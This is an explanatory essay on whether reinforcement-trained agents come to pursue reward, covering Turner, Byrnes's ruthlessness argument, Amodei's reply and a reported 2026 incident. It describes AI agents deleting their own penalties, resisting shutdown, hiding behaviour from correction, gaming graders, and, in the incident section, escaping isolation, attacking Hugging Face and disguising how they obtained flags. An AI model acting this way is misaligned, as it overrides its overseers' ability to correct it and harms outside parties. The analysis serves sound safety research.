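PPO, and by extension GRPO, belong to the family of methods that Turner discussed, but language models raise a different difficulty because they have read about reward, training and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022, Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In 2025, he added that he had not understood how pretraining could supply thoughts about reward, and that reinforcement might well strengthen them.

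Turner also allowed that varied training could favour reward-seeking. If an agent is trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, its maze habits are of little use in writing sonnets. Thinking about what will earn reward helps with both tasks, so learning strengthens it twice as often as a habit that helps with only one. Current language models are trained on far more than two kinds of task.

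*When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the claim fails even for model-free policy methods, because of meta-learning, in which an agent learns how to learn. Suppose an agent plays thousands of short games with two levers. In each game only one lever pays, and the paying lever changes at random from game to game. An agent that always pulls the same lever wins half the time. It does better if it tries one, sees whether it pays and then sticks with the lever that does. Ordinary model-free training can produce this policy, and the trained agent then looks for reward within each game, using rewards it has just seen. If someone added a third lever that paid more, an agent that had also learned to explore would find it and stay with it.

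These exceptions cover many of the cases that matter in practice. Turner's argument shows that reinforcement need not produce an agent that wants reward, but it gives much less reason to expect that agents won't want reward if they plan, know how training works and have practised many tasks.

### Weak and strong wishes for reward

Wireheading is when an agent acts directly on its own reward signal instead of earning reward in the intended way. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers how far a planner with learned values would go towards wireheading. He compares the planner to an agent with desires and a little demon, representing the learning rule, that edits those desires whenever a reward differs from what they predicted. The agent and the demon together tend towards maximum reward, but the agent itself pursues its current desires.

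Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, "I want more reward, other things being equal", from a strong one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. He thinks almost everyone has something like the weak drive but almost nobody has the strong one, since people like to feel good but also care about their children.

He gives two main reasons to expect only a weak drive. The first is that credit goes mostly to what was on the agent's mind shortly before the surprise, and the reward signal comes slightly too late. He calls the second "finders keepers", and psychologists call it blocking. For example, a child learns that candy brings a reward of 10, and the weight on candy reaches 10. Years later they learn that eating candy also produces certain signals in the brain. Both concepts are now active when they eat candy, but the predicted reward already matches the actual reward of 10, so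 the error is 0 and the weight on "signals in my brain" stays at 0.

Finders keepers protects the earlier value only while that value predicts reward accurately. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Skade describes a chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings. The critic could learn to favour answers that the chatbot believes are true, or answers that the user will believe are true. The two usually agree, but raters sometimes reward a convincing falsehood or mark down a truth they don't accept.

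The update rule shows the effect a few such mistakes can have. Suppose the weight on "true" starts at 1 and the weight on "the user will believe it" starts at 0. The reward is 1 when the user believes the answer and 0 otherwise, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Answer | Guess at first | Reward | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| False but believed | 0 | 1 | "The user will believe it" rises to 0.1 |
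| True but not believed | 1 | 0 | "True" falls to 0.9 |

After one mistake of each kind, the weights still add up to 1, so the critic's estimates are still correct for answers that are both true and believed. Those answers therefore never correct the drift. After ten mistakes of each kind, "true", which came first, has lost most of its weight and is down to 0.35, while "the user will believe it" is up to 0.65.

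Skade suggests two ways to reduce the problem. Developers could keep the AI from knowing about reward and the people who give it, though this is difficult with an AI trained on internet text. Or they could instil good values early and stop training the critic before it learns to value reward, but any mistakes in those values would then go uncorrected.

### A reward component that has never fired

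An agent's learned values can also fail to reflect part of its reward function. Byrnes points out that a part that has never fired has had no influence on those values. If the agent understands its own design and can change it, it may delete that part before it fires.

A hypothetical factory robot gets a reward of 1 for each item it makes and loses 10,000 if it injures a worker. It has never injured anyone. At full speed it makes 1,000 items a week with a 5% chance of an injury, and at a careful speed it makes 800 with no risk.

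A planner that applies the reward function scores full speed at 1,000 − 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 and careful speed at 800, so it works carefully from the first day. A planner with learned values may know about the penalty, as a person can know that heroin is rewarding without wanting it, but it values only items, so it scores full speed at 1,000. It can also predict that after one injury the penalty would make it want to slow down and make 200 fewer items a week. By its present values, that is a loss, and it can avoid the loss by deleting the penalty now.

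A person reasons in the same way when they refuse heroin because it would change what they care about. An agent with this foresight protects its bad values from correction as well as its good values from bad influences. Byrnes notes that people care about some changes far more than others. He would not mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children.

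An agent could, in principle, value being corrected. Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Byrnes thinks the right rewards might produce this attitude, but he suspects designers would need tools to find the relevant concept inside the world model and check its value. Without that, he expects an agent that understands its situation to sabotage the process that edits its desires.

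None of this applies to MuZero or Dreamer, which have no information about their own training and cannot edit it. The example requires an agent that understands its training code, can access it, and expects to benefit from changing it.

### The argument for ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argued that agents which choose actions by reinforcement and search will tend to be ruthless, whichever of these planners they resemble. A ruthless agent, in his sense, will lie, cheat or harm people whenever it serves its ends. His argument starts by asking how an AI system that can run an innovative company for years finds the right actions among so many wrong ones. He sees only two explanations that work in practice. The system may imitate skilled people, or it may have goals and search for whatever actions achieve them. He calls the second consequentialism.

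Search doesn't favor the methods a designer had in mind over those the designer forgot to rule out. Joel Lehman and colleagues described a well-known case in 2018, in which a student evolved programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program won by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. Researchers call this specification gaming. Byrnes argues that more capable agents will do the same with goals in the real world, for example by treating "it's good if the human is happy" as a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" as "it's bad to get caught".

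A system that understood what its designers meant would not necessarily avoid this. Byrnes imagines aliens who announce that they created humanity but made a mistake, and that people were supposed to eat their own children. People would understand the message but have no wish to comply.

If a trained judge replaces the written reward, a capable agent that spent years maximising the judge's score would probably find behaviour that scores well but makes no sense to people. Similarly, a picture that maximises an image classifier's output usually looks like nonsense to a person. Even if the reward is right, the value function may extend it wrongly to new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Hamrick and colleagues saw a small version of this when their agents searched unusual Sokoban positions and misjudged them.

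Foresight makes such mistakes harder to correct. If a robot values a clean floor and expects to be switched off tomorrow, it also expects the floor to get dirtier, so it rates preventing the shutdown highly even if it has no fear of death. Byrnes compares this to taking an umbrella when it looks like rain. Developers have usually dealt with bad behaviour by spotting it, patching it and retraining. That works on a program that plays noughts and crosses, but an agent that predicts the patch has a reason to hide the behaviour.

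The argument is strongest on specification gaming, which has appeared in many experiments. The further claim that agents would deceive and overpower people relies more on reasoning about agents nobody has built. Byrnes calls reinforcement and search a terrifying way to build general AI, but he doesn't think disaster is guaranteed, and he thinks a solution probably exists.

### Why people are an exception

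Byrnes thinks human brains choose actions through reinforcement and search, so if these make agents ruthless, people should be ruthless too. He says people are an exception because of what their brains reward. Most AI reward functions score what an agent visibly does, whereas some human rewards, such as imagined approval, depend on what a person is thinking.

Suppose someone would gain 5 points by lying but has a 10% chance of being caught and losing 20. If that is the only penalty, the lie is worth 5 − 0.1 × 20 = +3 points, and a planner tells it. Now suppose that imagining a friend's disapproval also subtracts 4 points immediately. The lie is then worth −1, and the person tells the truth, even though the chance of being caught hasn't changed. Skade uses this account to explain why most people hesitate to lie even when they are very unlikely to be caught.

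Byrnes doubts that AI systems will acquire a drive to be kind by accident. Evolution shaped reward functions by trial and error over many generations, but a company can't afford to repeat a large training run millions of times to find one that makes the system kind. Someone would have to know roughly what reward function to write, and he says nobody does yet.

Some also suggest that laws and markets would keep a selfish agent in line, as they do many selfish people. Byrnes accepts that such an agent would cooperate as long as cooperation benefited it. He compares the situation to choosing someone to live with. People want to know whether that person is actually kind, because someone who only acts kindly may stop when circumstances change. He thinks circumstances will change once AI systems are numerous and capable enough to take what they want.

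### Whether real models are single-minded

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the closely related argument that training on many different tasks will teach a model to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei says this assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complex than that. He thinks models pick up a wide range of human-like motives and characters, or "personas", from pretraining, and that later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

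*On The Adolescence of Technology* replies that single-mindedness is a "carefully argued conclusion", not a hidden assumption. Even an agent with several goals may devote nearly all its resources to one of them if the others are easier to satisfy.

Suppose an agent gets a value of 1 − e^(−x) from spending x units of resources on gardens, and 1 − 1/(1 + y) from spending y units on paperclips. Both values approach 1 as spending grows, but the value from gardens does so much faster. The agent does best when spending one more unit on either one would add the same value, which happens when e^(−x) = 1/(1 + y)².

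| Total resources | Share spent on gardens | Value from gardens (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.999999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | almost exactly 1 |

With a million units, the agent looks obsessed with paperclips, yet the gardens are doing about as well as they could. If the gardens stood for people living good lives, people would have almost everything the agent could value for them, despite getting a tiny share of the resources. So the calculation supports the claim about spending, but it does not show that a mixture of goals is dangerous, which depends on whether the mixture includes people's welfare. Byrnes makes this point himself when he says that an agent devoted to paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one devoted to paperclips alone.

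Byrnes can also accept most of Amodei's evidence, because it comes from language models, which he thinks get their abilities mainly from imitation. He expects such models either to remain limited by what people have written or to come to rely on consequentialism, in which case ruthlessness would return. A reader of the essay suggested a third possibility, that a model might learn to pursue distant goals by imitating people who do so, and keep those people's social instincts. Byrnes replied that the influence of pretraining would fade over a long period of independent learning. Nobody has run a model for long enough to test this, and the argument depends heavily on how quickly that influence would fade.

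A critic of Amodei's essay argued that an AI system that never sought power would be too weak for what people want from it, and that even if it were strong enough, someone else could build a more powerful one that did seek control. A defender of Amodei's position replied that a coding agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximise the probability that the code exists. So an agent could be useful without being ruthless, at least for some kinds of work. The defender accepted that a power-seeking agent might be more powerful, but treated the danger of someone building one as a separate argument.

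Amodei still thinks models could be dangerous. He notes that they have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, and he expects some of their odd behaviours to be coherent, persistent and destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether danger is the expected result of the training method or one of many things that could go wrong.

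### Values that attach to honesty or loyalty

Another objection is that capable agents will plan, and consequentialism will make them effective, but their values will determine whether they are ruthless. A planner with a learned value function uses that function to score the futures it predicts, so it pursues whatever concepts the function favours. Those could include honesty, loyalty, prudence or keeping promises. An agent that strongly valued honesty would search for honest plans as hard as another agent searches for profitable ones.

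The reader who raised this objection to Byrnes's essay also saw a problem with it. A long search may find plans that the value function wrongly scores as honest, and the more plans the agent compares, the more the best score tends to be inflated by error. Suppose every available plan is equally honest, and each score contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring plan out of ten will seem about 1.5 points more honest than it is, and the best out of a thousand will seem about 3.2 points more honest.

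But a planner faces the same danger with its world model, which is why MuZero's search needs a prior that keeps it close to familiar actions. Any agent that works well in the real world must have some protection against plans that look good only because of its errors, and this protection might also help keep its idea of honesty from being distorted.

The protection may not carry over completely. An agent that wrongly predicts a bridge will hold learns from the error when the bridge falls, but nothing corrects an agent that wrongly classes a misleading answer as honest if the user is satisfied. The problem is worse for Skade's chatbot, because the ratings reward the error. So the objection shows that a planner could be honest and that Byrnes's conclusion depends on which rewards designers can write, but not that ordinary human ratings would produce an honest planner.

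### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a large real example from July 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards, models escaped controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model did most of this.

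In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

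The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing solutions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that this was also the reason the agents gave most often in their written reasoning.

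These agents look like planners that pursue reward, but they may have been pursuing something that had accompanied reward in the past. They cared more about the scorer's verdict than about doing the task as intended, and many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. However, developers normally use evaluation scores to measure a model, without training it on the result. If that was so here, a pass would have brought the agents no reward.

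The incident fits at least three of the four designs:

| What the agents did | Policy shaped by past reward | Planner that pursues reward | Planner with learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated the scorer for days | Similar behaviour had earned reward in training | They expected a pass to bring reward | Passing had become valuable in itself |
| Risked their own tasks to help others | Cooperation had earned reward in training | They had little to lose, or counted other agents' rewards as their own | They valued the group's success |
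| Tried to disguise how they got the flags | They had learned to make work look acceptable to graders | They expected the scorer to punish cheating | They valued looking legitimate to the scorer |

Training could plausibly have produced the habits in the second column. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If runs that used the boards earned more reward, training would have strengthened the habit of looking for them, even if no agent ever thought about reward.

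The agents' willingness to help one another is the hardest behaviour to explain if each agent was simply pursuing its own score. Some deliberately risked failing so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. Many of them already expected to fail, so they were often giving up less than it seems. One agent that recruited volunteers told another that it had no score left to lose and that the experiment could save hundreds. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to agree.

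The evidence about ruthlessness is also mixed. The agents attacked an outside company to cheat on a test, much as Byrnes's argument would predict. But they were also generally inclined to help their peers, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they tried to alter transcripts, they were targeting the scorer. This is closer to Amodei's picture of mixed motives, though it fits the dangerous version, in which strange behaviour is also coherent and persistent.

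The question remains open because the evidence has several gaps. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI could check which actions reward had strengthened. Wijk and colleagues had to rely for much of the reading on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its behaviour. An agent might write "I need to understand the scorer" because it wanted reward, because it wanted to pass, or because training had made such sentences common in this situation.

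Whether the agents were following habits or pursuing reward would affect how developers respond. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and then stopping or asking for help. This training should replace bad habits with better ones if the agents were following habits, but if they were pursuing reward, it might teach them to stop only when they expected a grader to check.

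Turner's definition suggests a more direct test. Experimenters could have an agent choose between getting a pass without doing the task and finishing the task without getting a pass, then repeat the offer after convincing it that nobody would record or train on the result. An agent that valued the task would finish it both times. One that pursued reward would take the pass only when it expected the pass to count, while one that had come to value passing might take it both times. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the model that did most of the hacking because they could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.
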